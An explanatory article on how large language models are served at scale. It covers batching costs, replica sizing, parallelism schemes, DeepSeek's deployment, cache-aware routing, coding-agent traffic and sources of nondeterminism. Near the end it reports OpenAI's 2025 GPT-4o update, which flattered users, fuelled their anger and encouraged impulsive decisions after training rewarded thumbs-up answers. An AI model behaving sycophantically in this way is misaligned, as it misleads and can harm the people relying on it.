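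| Length of each answer (tokens) | Total tokens per second, 1 request | Total tokens per second, 64 requests | Gain | Tokens per second for each of the 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 175 | 7,380 | 42× | 115 |
| 8,000 | 175 | 6,438 | 37× | 101 |
| 32,000 | 171 | 3,842 | 22.5× | 60 |

Length makes almost no difference to a request running alone, because reading the weights takes up most of each step, but it matters a great deal when 64 requests run together. SGLang, another widely used serving system, gained even less, 18.8-fold, at 32,000 tokens.

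Feng and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the vLLM results. Each step takes a fixed 5.7 milliseconds, plus 0.035 milliseconds per session, plus an amount proportional to the total length of all contexts. For 64 sessions of 2,000 tokens each, the last amount is about 1 millisecond. At 32,000 tokens each, it is about 17 milliseconds, three times the fixed time that batching is meant to spread across sessions. The formula matched all 18 measurements to within 2.8% and predicted two further tests, with answers of 65,000 tokens, to within 1%. These results support the account that sessions share the model's weights but have separate caches, at least for a dense model on one machine.

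These tests kept the number of requests constant, but real traffic is uneven. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests at once to a 72-billion-weight model on eight chips, and 11 of the requests produced extremely long answers. The ordinary requests finished within 105 seconds, during which the model generated about 3,700 tokens a second. The 11 long ones went on for about three hours at a combined 130 tokens a second, and their caches left little room for a bigger batch.

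When requests arrived at a steady rate of one a second, nine very long answers raised the median time for an ordinary request only from 11.3 to 11.7 seconds. But ordinary users who arrived in the last three minutes, when the long answers had built up large caches, waited 17.6 seconds. The provider bears most of the expense, because it charges a fixed price per token while each additional token of a long answer takes more chip time than the one before.

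### When another replica is better

If 606 people use the model from the worked example, with contexts short enough to ignore, one H100 gives each of them 24 tokens a second at 4 cents per million tokens. With two H100s, each holding a full copy of the weights, 303 people share each chip and each person gets 47 tokens a second. The cost per million tokens is still 4 cents, because the second chip doubles both the rent and the number of tokens. Erdil concludes that once requests exceed b*, a provider should send them to another replica rather than enlarge the batch.

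The choice is less clear when demand falls between multiples of b*. With 400 users, one replica would give each user 36 tokens a second at 4 cents, while two would give each 47 at 6 cents. Below b*, splitting users across replicas raises the cost without making answers faster. Two replicas with 150 users each cost twice as much per token as one with 300. For the same reason, a model with its own weights and few users is expensive to run.

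Patil measured this pattern on an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 256. At one request a second, fewer than two requests were in progress on average, and a million output tokens cost $7.60 with the GPU rented at $6.98 an hour. At 25 requests a second, the cost fell to 37 cents. Going from 50 to 100 requests a second saved only one cent per million tokens, while the median wait for the first token rose from 0.4 to 2.6 seconds. At 200, the wait rose to 3.7 seconds and the cost did not change.

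A provider that promises quick answers has to stop adding requests to a batch even earlier. Patil required 99% of requests to receive their first token within 0.3 seconds and each later token within 0.05 seconds. Of the rates he tested, 25 requests a second was the highest that met both limits, at 18% above the lowest possible cost. The theoretical full batch is therefore an upper limit, and when a provider adds a replica depends on how long its customers will wait.

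With longer contexts, a chip can run out of memory before it becomes too slow. A second H100 with its own copy of the 70-billion-weight model adds only 10 gigabytes for caches, because the weights take up the rest. If the two chips shared one copy, they would have 90 gigabytes for caches instead of 20, but would have to exchange data for every token.

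## Why the chips are divided into many replicas

Chips that share one copy of the weights have to exchange results many times for every token, and with thousands of chips these exchanges take far longer than the computation itself. This makes it impractical for a whole data centre to share one copy, although in principle it could, just as two chips can. Sharing one copy would mean that the company loaded the weights only once and that all the data centre's users took part in one joint computation.

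### The fastest possible replica

A model mostly multiplies vectors by large grids of weights, called matrices. Tensor parallelism splits every matrix across several chips, which work on the same token together. Ten chips can then read the weights in a tenth of the time one chip would need. But each chip produces only a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before the next multiplication can start. A standard layer has four multiplications in sequence, so the chips running Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, exchange results 320 times per token.

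Each exchange usually involves little data, and delay accounts for most of the time it takes. Erdil notes that one common method takes 30 microseconds to combine results within a server of eight H100s, even if the result is a single byte.

His simplest formula for the delay assumes that the chips pass results around a ring. With R chips in the ring, an exchange takes 2(R − 1) hops, half of them to add up the partial results and half to send the totals back round. If engineers cut the matrices along both rows and columns, each ring needs only about √G of the replica's G chips. Let r be the time one chip would take to read all the weights, and a the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time for one hop. At the critical batch size, where arithmetic takes no longer than reading,

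token latency = r/G + 2a(√G − 1).

Adding chips shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The latency is lowest where its derivative with respect to G is zero:

−r/G² + a/√G = 0, which gives G = (r/a)^(2/3).

At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, and one H100 would take 42.4 milliseconds to read it, so r is 42.4 milliseconds. A hop takes about 1 microsecond, so a is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio r/a is about 133, and raising it to the power of 2/3 gives 26 chips. The latency is then about 4.3 milliseconds, and Erdil puts the top speed at 234 tokens a second.

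| Chips in the replica | Reading the weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 19.6 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 63.4 | 16 |

The last rows are too pessimistic, because engineers would connect so many chips as a tree, in which the number of steps grows much more slowly with the number of chips. Erdil's fuller model uses NVIDIA's delay figures for trees, by which an exchange takes about 17 microseconds in a replica of 26 chips and about 60 microseconds in one of 10,000.

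Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s and 116,000 users with short contexts. If it divides the chips into 384 replicas of 26, each replica serves 303 users, and each user gets about 140 tokens a second. If all the chips form one replica, each user gets fewer than 50 tokens a second, even if the links between chips have unlimited bandwidth. Real links would lower that further, because their bandwidth is limited and a larger batch means more data in every exchange. Using a single replica would save little memory, since the 384 copies of the weights fill only 54 of the data centre's 800 terabytes, or about 7%.

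The formula also implies that a dense model's latency grows roughly with the square root of its size, if larger models add layers at the usual rate. Erdil compares this with the lowest latencies that Reiner Pope and colleagues reported in 2022 for three sizes of Google's PaLM model. With 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, the model took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Square-root scaling from the smallest model gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against making too much of the match, since the formula omits several effects that seem to cancel out.

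### What cost does to the size

A provider wouldn't normally build the fastest possible replica, because the last few tokens per second are expensive. Erdil's fuller model optimizes the trade-off between speed and cost. It also includes speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts tokens for the large one to check. This is why the last column gives a slightly higher speed for GPT-4 than the simple formula does.

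| Model | Chips for top speed, simple formula | Tokens per second | Chips once cost counts, fuller model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 | 7 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | – | 8 | 61 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 | – | – |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | – | – | 23 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 54 | 116 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 | 100 | 61 |

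The GPT-4 figures rely on an outside estimate of its design, which OpenAI has not published. All the figures were calculated in 2025 for H100 chips and for models that were already ageing. With better chips, the fastest replica needs fewer of them. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, Erdil calculates that it uses 102 of NVIDIA's V100 chips, 32 of the newer A100s, or 24 H100s. Models have also grown over time, which raises the number of chips needed. But even the largest number in the table is far below the tens of thousands of chips used to train a leading model.

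### Why training joins the copies and inference does not

Those tens of thousands of chips also hold many copies of the weights. In data parallelism, each copy processes a different part of the training text and computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change. If each copy applied only its own gradient, the copies would become different models, so they average their gradients at every step before changing any weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a gradient at two bytes per number is 140 gigabytes, so training clusters need very fast networks. But the copies can process millions of tokens between exchanges, so a delay of some microseconds matters much less than it does in decode.

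Inference doesn't change the weights, so there are no gradients to average. As Erdil points out, data parallelism then needs no communication once a request has reached a copy of the model. A cluster that worked as one system during training can serve users as hundreds of replicas that never communicate with each other, and the company can put them in different countries.

Another way to divide a model is by layers. In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips might hold the first 20 layers, the next group the following 20, and so on. A token still has to pass through all the layers in order, so it doesn't arrive any sooner. A pipeline of four groups also needs four batches in progress, or some groups will sit idle. A provider could get the same effect by giving each group a full copy of the model and one of the four batches, and would avoid passing data between groups.

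Pipelines are therefore useful mainly when a model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory. Erdil finds that on H100s this matters only at low speeds. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes, so above about 41 tokens a second it can't read all of its memory for each token, and more capacity wouldn't help. Groq is an exception. It spreads a model over long pipelines because each of its chips has only about 230 megabytes of very fast memory. In the 2024 data that Erdil used, Groq generated tokens two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips.

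The largest open models have made memory a problem again. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 180 gigabytes of memory for each NVIDIA B200 chip, so a server with eight of them has 1,440 gigabytes. The weights would leave almost no room for users' contexts. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, a benchmark of coding agents by the same chip research firm, report that K3 doesn't fit on such a server and has to run across several. They think Anthropic's largest models are of a similar size.

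### How mixture-of-experts models enlarge replicas

K3 and most other large open models are mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer consists of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small built-in selector picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because in most layers it picks 8 of 256 experts (plus one that every token uses). This saves a great deal of arithmetic. It saves much less reading, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one in s of its experts for each token and the choices are independent, a batch of b tokens uses a share of

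1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of the experts in a layer. For DeepSeek-V3, s is 32. One user's token needs 3% of the experts, but 32 users need 64% of them between them, and 100 users need 96%.

With a large batch, the chips therefore read nearly all 671 billion weights but do arithmetic with only 37 billion per token. Each weight they read is used for fewer of the batch's tokens, so it takes more users to keep the arithmetic units busy. On the H100, the critical batch size rises from 303 to 303 × 671/37, or about 5,500. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion weights of which 49 billion are active, would need a batch of almost 9,900. These figures ignore the memory contexts take up, and one server could not hold that many contexts of ordinary length.

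Expert parallelism solves this by placing different experts on different chips. At each layer, the chips send every token's vector to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that each chip does the whole calculation for its own experts, so the chips don't all have to combine partial results as they do in tensor parallelism. If a token uses eight experts, its vector goes to at most eight chips, whether the replica has 16 chips or 144. Erdil concludes that a provider can spread a model out until each chip holds a single expert with little increase in the data sent, although more of that data must travel over the slower links between servers.

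DeepSeek's account, known in English as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), gives two reasons for spreading a model's experts over many chips. A bigger replica can process a bigger batch, so each expert handles more tokens at once. Each chip also holds fewer experts, so it has less to read from memory and finishes sooner.

Each chip in these replicas keeps a full set of the attention weights, which are much smaller than the expert weights, along with the KV caches of its own sessions. The chips can therefore compute attention separately, but they work together to run the experts at almost every layer.

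That makes every chip depend on the slowest. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of V4 Pro, one chip could be busy with a series of long prompts while all the others waited with half-written answers. SGLang's developers changed the schedule so that some decode steps had to run between prompts. Output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token also rose, from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The same problem can arise if some experts are used much more than others. Developers train models to use their experts about equally, but as vLLM's developers explain, real requests can still leave some chips idle while others have long queues. vLLM, like DeepSeek's software, therefore rearranges the experts as demand changes and can keep extra copies of the busiest ones.

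### How many replicas DeepSeek ran

DeepSeek is one of the few companies that have published enough for outsiders to count the replicas behind a large public service. Its account covers 24 hours in late February 2025, when its chatbot was one of the most popular in the world. The service used 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for China.

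DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. A prefill group had 4 servers (32 chips) and a decode group had 18 servers (144 chips), according to *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025). Each group held all the weights, so each counts as a replica. DeepSeek did not say how many groups of each kind it had, but this can be worked out from its traffic figures.

During those 24 hours, the service received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or about 7.0 million and 1.9 million a second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's text, says a server averages 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. Dividing the traffic by these speeds gives about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which add up to almost exactly the 227 that DeepSeek reported.

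| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Servers per replica | 4 | 18 |
| Average number of servers | 95 | 131 |
| Average number of replicas | 24 | 7 |
| Replicas at the peak, if the proportions stayed the same | 29 | 9 |

So the whole service ran on about 31 replicas on average and 38 at the peak. Together they held two models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, which have the same design but different weights.

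DeepSeek reported that each user got 20 to 22 tokens a second, which means that a server was writing about 700 answers at once and a decode replica nearly 13,000, more than twice the critical batch size of 5,500. At the $2 per chip-hour that both DeepSeek and Erdil assume, decoding cost about 30 cents per million output tokens. Erdil's best compromise for the same model, a replica of 54 chips with a batch of 247, is over five times as fast for each user but costs $1.10 per million, so DeepSeek evidently cared more about cost than speed.

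The number of replicas also changed over the day. DeepSeek used all its servers for inference during the busiest hours and moved some to research and training at night. It could do this because the remaining replicas could run without the ones it removed.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a later reproduction of the approach on 96 H100s, which processed 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server. These figures aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's, because LMSYS used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek had real traffic and counted cached input tokens. Providers can also run these models on far fewer chips. The default setup in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* guide is a single server with eight H200s. A replica of that size is enough for a company with few users, though each token will cost more.

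### Racks that link 72 chips

For years, the server was the natural boundary of a replica. An H100 can receive 450 gigabytes a second from the other chips in its server, but only 50 from chips in other servers. NVIDIA's newer NVL72 systems extend the fast links to all 72 chips in a rack. A GB200 NVL72 rack has about 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of Kimi K3 at four bits per weight.

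Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 chip running DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model, produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Some of that 4.4-fold difference may come from software. Wing VC also reports that one of AMD's chips became 19 times as fast between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source serving program.

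A rack of 72 linked chips can be divided into smaller replicas. For V4 Pro on GB300 racks, a later version of the GB200, the efficient setups Quilici and colleagues describe include decode replicas of 32 chips. Another setup combines three prefill replicas of eight chips with one decode replica of 16. The best setup for MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights, had only two chips. None of the best decode setups for M3 used expert parallelism, probably because there were too few simultaneous sessions to keep all the experts busy. Ordinary servers also gave more output per dollar than racks for this model. Quilici and colleagues attribute this partly to the software that directs requests, which became a bottleneck on the racks, and partly to a lack of well-tuned code for spreading M3 over many chips. The best replica size therefore depends on the model, the traffic and the state of the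 software.

The newest public figures come from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark published in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compares two systems running Kimi K3 for agents, both fast enough to give each user at least 50 tokens a second:

| System | Chips used | Requests at once | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (provisional) | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 |

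The benchmark lists the number of chips but not the number of replicas they held, so 32 and 48 are upper limits on the size of a replica. Both racks link 72 chips, so the difference comes from the chips, their links and the software. In August, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had reported up to 30 times the output per megawatt with V4 Pro, whereas the November comparison showed about 11 times.

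Even on one kind of rack, output depends heavily on how long users are willing to wait. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a Vera Rubin system handling five requests at once gave each user 161 tokens a second, and nine out of ten users saw their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, but each user got only 32 tokens a second, and it took 9.2 seconds for nine out of ten users to see their first token.

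Arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes the index, which expresses a chip's performance as a number of GB300s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

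### More speed without more chips

Speculative decoding is one way around the limit on speed. The large model checks all the drafted tokens in one run, which saves time both on reading the weights and on exchanging data between chips.

The method doesn't change the quality of the answers, because the rule for accepting tokens exactly reproduces the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model would write "rabbit" with a probability of 60% and "habit" with 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The system always accepts "habit", which the small model proposes too rarely. It accepts "rabbit" 75% of the time (60/80) and replaces each rejected "rabbit" with "habit". "Rabbit" then appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases, and "habit" in the other 40%.

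If the small model drafts γ tokens and the large one accepts each with probability α, one round produces on average

(1 − α^γ)/(1 − α)

tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, four drafted tokens yield an average of 2.95. Take the top speeds from the simple formula, at which Llama 3 70B needs 4.3 milliseconds for a run and Llama 3 8B about 1. Four drafts and one check then take 8.4 milliseconds, or 2.8 per token, so the speed rises from 234 to about 350 tokens a second on the same 26 chips. A slower drafting model would reduce the gain, and so would text that is hard to predict.

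Some models don't need a separate drafting model. DeepSeek trained V3 with an extra module that predicts tokens beyond the next one, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains. Speculative decoding has also influenced how engineers divide models between chips. Until recently, vLLM couldn't combine it with pipeline parallelism, which Quilici and colleagues blame for the poor results of B200 servers with Kimi K3.

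The gain is largest for big dense models. For Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, Erdil calculates that speculative decoding raises the speed of the best setup from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33. The best setup also uses fewer chips per replica, 23 instead of 31, and a smaller batch, 26 sessions instead of 80. A provider with 713 chips would therefore divide them into 31 replicas instead of 23.

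## How a serving system runs the replicas

A provider with 31 identical replicas needs software that picks one for each request and manages requests that arrive when all of them are busy. The choice of replica affects both cost and speed, because the one that handled a user's last message may still hold the conversation's KV cache.

### From arrival to the last token

*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that runs Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi. The system's central scheduler first decides whether to accept a request. Moonshot had more demand than its chips could meet and couldn't easily get more chips, so it had to turn some requests away at busy times. It's best to reject a request before prefill, because the prefill is wasted if no decode machine has room afterwards. A simple version of this rule made the load swing up and down, because decode machines that are full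 when a request arrives may have room by the time its prefill ends, or the other way round. Moonshot therefore began predicting the load a short time ahead.

A service with data centres in several parts of the world also has to choose a region for each request. *SkyWalker* (2025) proposes a load balancer in each region that keeps a rough record of the text cached by its own replicas and by those in other regions. When a region is crowded, its balancer can then send a request to another region that has the request's earlier text cached.

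Moonshot's scheduler next picks one group of machines for prefill and another for decode. The prefill machines load any keys and values already stored for the start of the prompt and compute the rest. They send each layer's keys and values to the decode machines as soon as that layer is finished, so much of the transfer happens during the computation. Once the whole cache has arrived, the decode machines check again that they have room and can still reject the request. If they accept it, it joins the decode batch at the next step. After the answer ends, the keys and values from prefill can stay in the servers' ordinary memory until the system needs the space.

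### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode share chips, new prompts delay answers already in progress. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a 13-billion-weight model on A100 chips, using prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 64. A chip that did both could handle 1.6 requests a second while meeting the latency limits for 90% of them. A chip that did only prefill managed 5.6, and one that did only decode managed 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip can therefore handle 10 requests a second together, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of a chip that does both.

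With this separation, each group needs its own copy of the weights, and the system must transfer every session's KV cache from one group to the other. Splitting prompts into chunks avoids both requirements, but the chips then have to reread the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one. Counting each chunk's own cache, N equal chunks require N(N + 1)/2 chunk reads, or 55 for ten chunks.

For a company with only a few servers, *RAPID-Serve* (2026) argues that using separate groups for prefill and decode can hurt performance more than it helps, especially with small models and long answers. Larger services don't always keep the two jobs strictly apart either. Moonshot lets a decode machine handle a prompt that is short enough not to delay other requests. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) also gives decode machines pieces of longer prompts, because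 their arithmetic units are often idle. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) instead separates the jobs further, by sending requests with long, uncached prompts to a different data centre with faster chips. That data centre then returns the KV cache to a local cluster for decode.

### Sending a session back to its cache

Prefix caching is the reuse of the keys and values of a prompt's opening tokens. Qin and colleagues give an example from Kimi's traffic, in which two requests arrived three seconds apart and shared their first 6,144 tokens. The second had 6,472 tokens, so only 328, or 5%, needed prefill. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* reports that 56% of DeepSeek's input tokens over one day came from a cache.

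*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.1 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. When a user sent another request to the same model, it came within 10 seconds about 80% of the time, and 99% of reuse happened within 15 minutes. A replica therefore doesn't have to keep a cache for long, provided the next request goes to that replica.

If the router ignores caches, a request is unlikely to reach a replica that still holds that customer's cache, and adding replicas makes it even less likely. If a customer sends λ requests a second and the router spreads them at random over R replicas, each replica receives a request from that customer every R/λ seconds on average. With 30 replicas and one request every 10 seconds, that is once every five minutes, and by then other customers' caches may have taken the space.

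Always sending a customer to the same replica solves this problem but can overload the replica. Zhong and colleagues treat a prefill machine as a queue. If each prompt takes D seconds and prompts arrive at random at a rate of R a second (R now stands for the rate), the average wait before prefill starts is

R · D² / (2(1 − R · D)).

Suppose two replicas share ten prompts a second, and each prompt takes 0.1 seconds to process. If each replica gets five prompts a second, the average wait is 0.05 seconds. If one replica gets nine of the ten, prompts there wait 0.45 seconds on average. But if that replica has much of the text in its cache and needs only 0.05 seconds per prompt, the average wait there falls to 0.02 seconds, and the uneven split is faster. Which split is better depends on how much prefill the cache saves.

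Cheng (2026), in *CacheRoute*, tested this trade-off at Meta on 30 replicas of Llama 3.3 70B, each running on two H100s. The requests were artificial but followed the statistics of a service that runs chatbots for many businesses, where about 4% of them sent 47% of the requests. Cheng looked for the highest request rate at which 99% of requests got their first token within 3.5 seconds.

| How the router chooses a replica | Input tokens from cache | Requests per second within the limit |
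|---|---|---|
| The less busy of two random replicas | 64% | 42 |
| Always the same one for each business | 87% | 30 |
| By recent history and current load (Preble) | 72% | 76 |
| By a plan that balances the expected load (CacheRoute) | 93% | 176 |

CacheRoute measures how often each business sends requests. Starting with the busiest, it assigns each business to the replica with the least expected load, then keeps the assignments fixed for a while. Fixed assignments that ignored load gave many more cache hits than random choice but no more capacity, because the busiest replica limited the whole system. Cheng wrote the version of Preble used in the tests, so its result may not match the original system's. In one comparison, with a 32-billion-weight model and different traffic, CacheRoute raised the cached share only from 1% to 12%, and capacity fell by a third to a half. Cheng therefore advises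 providers to replay their own traffic before they switch.

The router on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied compromises by picking, from the few least busy replicas, the one likely to have the most of the prompt in its cache. One heavy user's requests stayed mostly on one replica in a quiet hour but went to many in a busy hour, when several replicas stored copies of much the same context. In simulations, a router that put the cache first still kept the load on the replicas within 5% to 7% of an even split, because many requests had no earlier context and could go anywhere.

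The system can also move the cache instead of the request. Nixon and colleagues calculate that the cache for a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 27 gigabytes in MiniMax-M2.5 and would take 2.7 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabytes a second. They consider this too slow when so many users return within seconds. But an H100 can receive 50 gigabytes a second from other servers, which would cut the time to about half a second. The developers of vLLM (2026) have connected their serving system to a shared pool of caches in ordinary memory and on disks. Any replica can fetch a cache from the pool, so the router can give more weight to how busy each replica is.

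### What coding agents changed

SemiAnalysis built its AgentX benchmark from sessions in which its own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* explains that the published data keep the length and timing of every request but replace the content with artificial text. Agents send far longer requests than the people who used Kimi in 2024:

| | Kimi, 2024 | AgentX, 2026 |
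|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | 8,590 (mean) | 142,016 (median) |
| Output tokens per request | 182 (mean) | 444 (median) |
| Input that a large enough cache could supply | 55% | over 96% |

An agent works in turns. It reads a file or runs a test, for example, and the result joins the context, which then goes back to the model in full. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a session of n turns sends 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 such amounts in total, but only n of them are new. The reusable share is therefore

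1 − 2/(n + 1).

The median AgentX session has 43 turns, for which the formula gives a cache hit rate of 95.5%, close to the measured figure. At a 96% hit rate, a request of 142,000 tokens needs prefill for only about 5,700. If the cache is gone, all 142,000 tokens need prefill, about 25 times as many.

These caches take a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, the cache for a context of 142,000 tokens would take up about 47 gigabytes, more than half of an H100's memory. Newer models store less per token, but an agent's cache still takes up space while the agent waits for a test to finish. Serving systems therefore move caches to ordinary memory between turns. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that moving them raised vLLM's output by 82% and cut the average time per request by 47%.

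Long new prompts were another problem, because an agent's short turns had to wait behind them. vLLM's developers limited each prompt to 512 tokens per step, which left room for the short turns. This raised total throughput by up to 93% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the first token for long prompts took longer to arrive.

Sub-agents appear in 44% of the sessions. Some start with a copy of their parent's context and can reuse its cache, while others start afresh. Several often start at once, run for a couple of minutes and stop, so demand for memory comes in bursts. A serving system can have trouble telling them apart from unrelated conversations. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* reports that Anthropic had to add an identifier to Claude Code's requests before anyone recording the traffic could tell which sub-agents belonged together.

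AgentX covers only 393 sessions, all from one company and all with at least 20 requests, so it probably overstates how much caching helps agents in general. But agents account for much of today's traffic. According to figures from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). The difference in computing work is smaller, because most of the agents' tokens are text the model has already processed.

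### Failures, demand and customers' data

Replicas don't need each other's results, so when one fails, the others keep running. Sessions on the failed replica lose any KV caches that exist only there, but another replica can rebuild those caches from the transcripts.

Larger replicas make a breakdown more serious. DeepSeek had about seven decode replicas in early 2025, so losing one would have removed a seventh of its decode capacity and interrupted nearly 13,000 answers. The average context was about 5,000 tokens, so rebuilding the lost contexts would have meant processing about 65 million tokens. That would have taken all of DeepSeek's prefill servers about nine seconds at their usual speed.

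Providers can also add or remove replicas as demand changes, as DeepSeek did at night. Over two months, Nixon and colleagues saw the number of replicas running DeepSeek-V3 fall while the number of requests stayed roughly level. The requests had become shorter, so there were fewer tokens to process. Demand is highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, Greenwich time.

Keeping customers' caches separate reduces reuse only slightly, because different users rarely send the same text. Nixon and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most reuse takes place within one user's requests. The main exception is text that the operator writes, such as the instructions in Cheng's test, which were the same for every business and contained no customer data.

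### How alike the instances are

Two sessions with the same weights and the same prompt usually give different answers because the software draws each token at random. Developers can turn this off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. The answers should then be identical.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reported a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

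The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1. The software on a chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the replica. The resulting errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

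Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Most users wouldn't accept that slowdown to remove differences they never notice, but the new code helps researchers who need to repeat an experiment exactly.

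Faults can make replicas differ much more than rounding does. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 affected many more requests after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, nearly twice the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected in the worst hour. The share of users affected is expected to be higher than the share of requests when people send many requests each. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 40 separate requests would have a 27% chance of having at least one misrouted. The risk also depended on where people had bought access, with the share of misrouted requests peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

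An earlier workaround had hidden the bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the program that prepares code for Google's TPUs converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token disappeared from the list. Anthropic worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed the batch-size bug, which was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

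Anthropic took weeks to work out what was happening. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Claude often recovered from a single bad token, so the company's tests missed the decline. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

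A fault in the weights themselves affects everyone who uses the model, including every agent in a team that runs on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked harmless. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

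During Anthropic's routing error, a misrouted request would have got a normal answer from the right server. Once OpenAI's new version was everywhere, sending requests to a different replica could not help, because the replicas were working correctly but all had the wrong weights. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions, which softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

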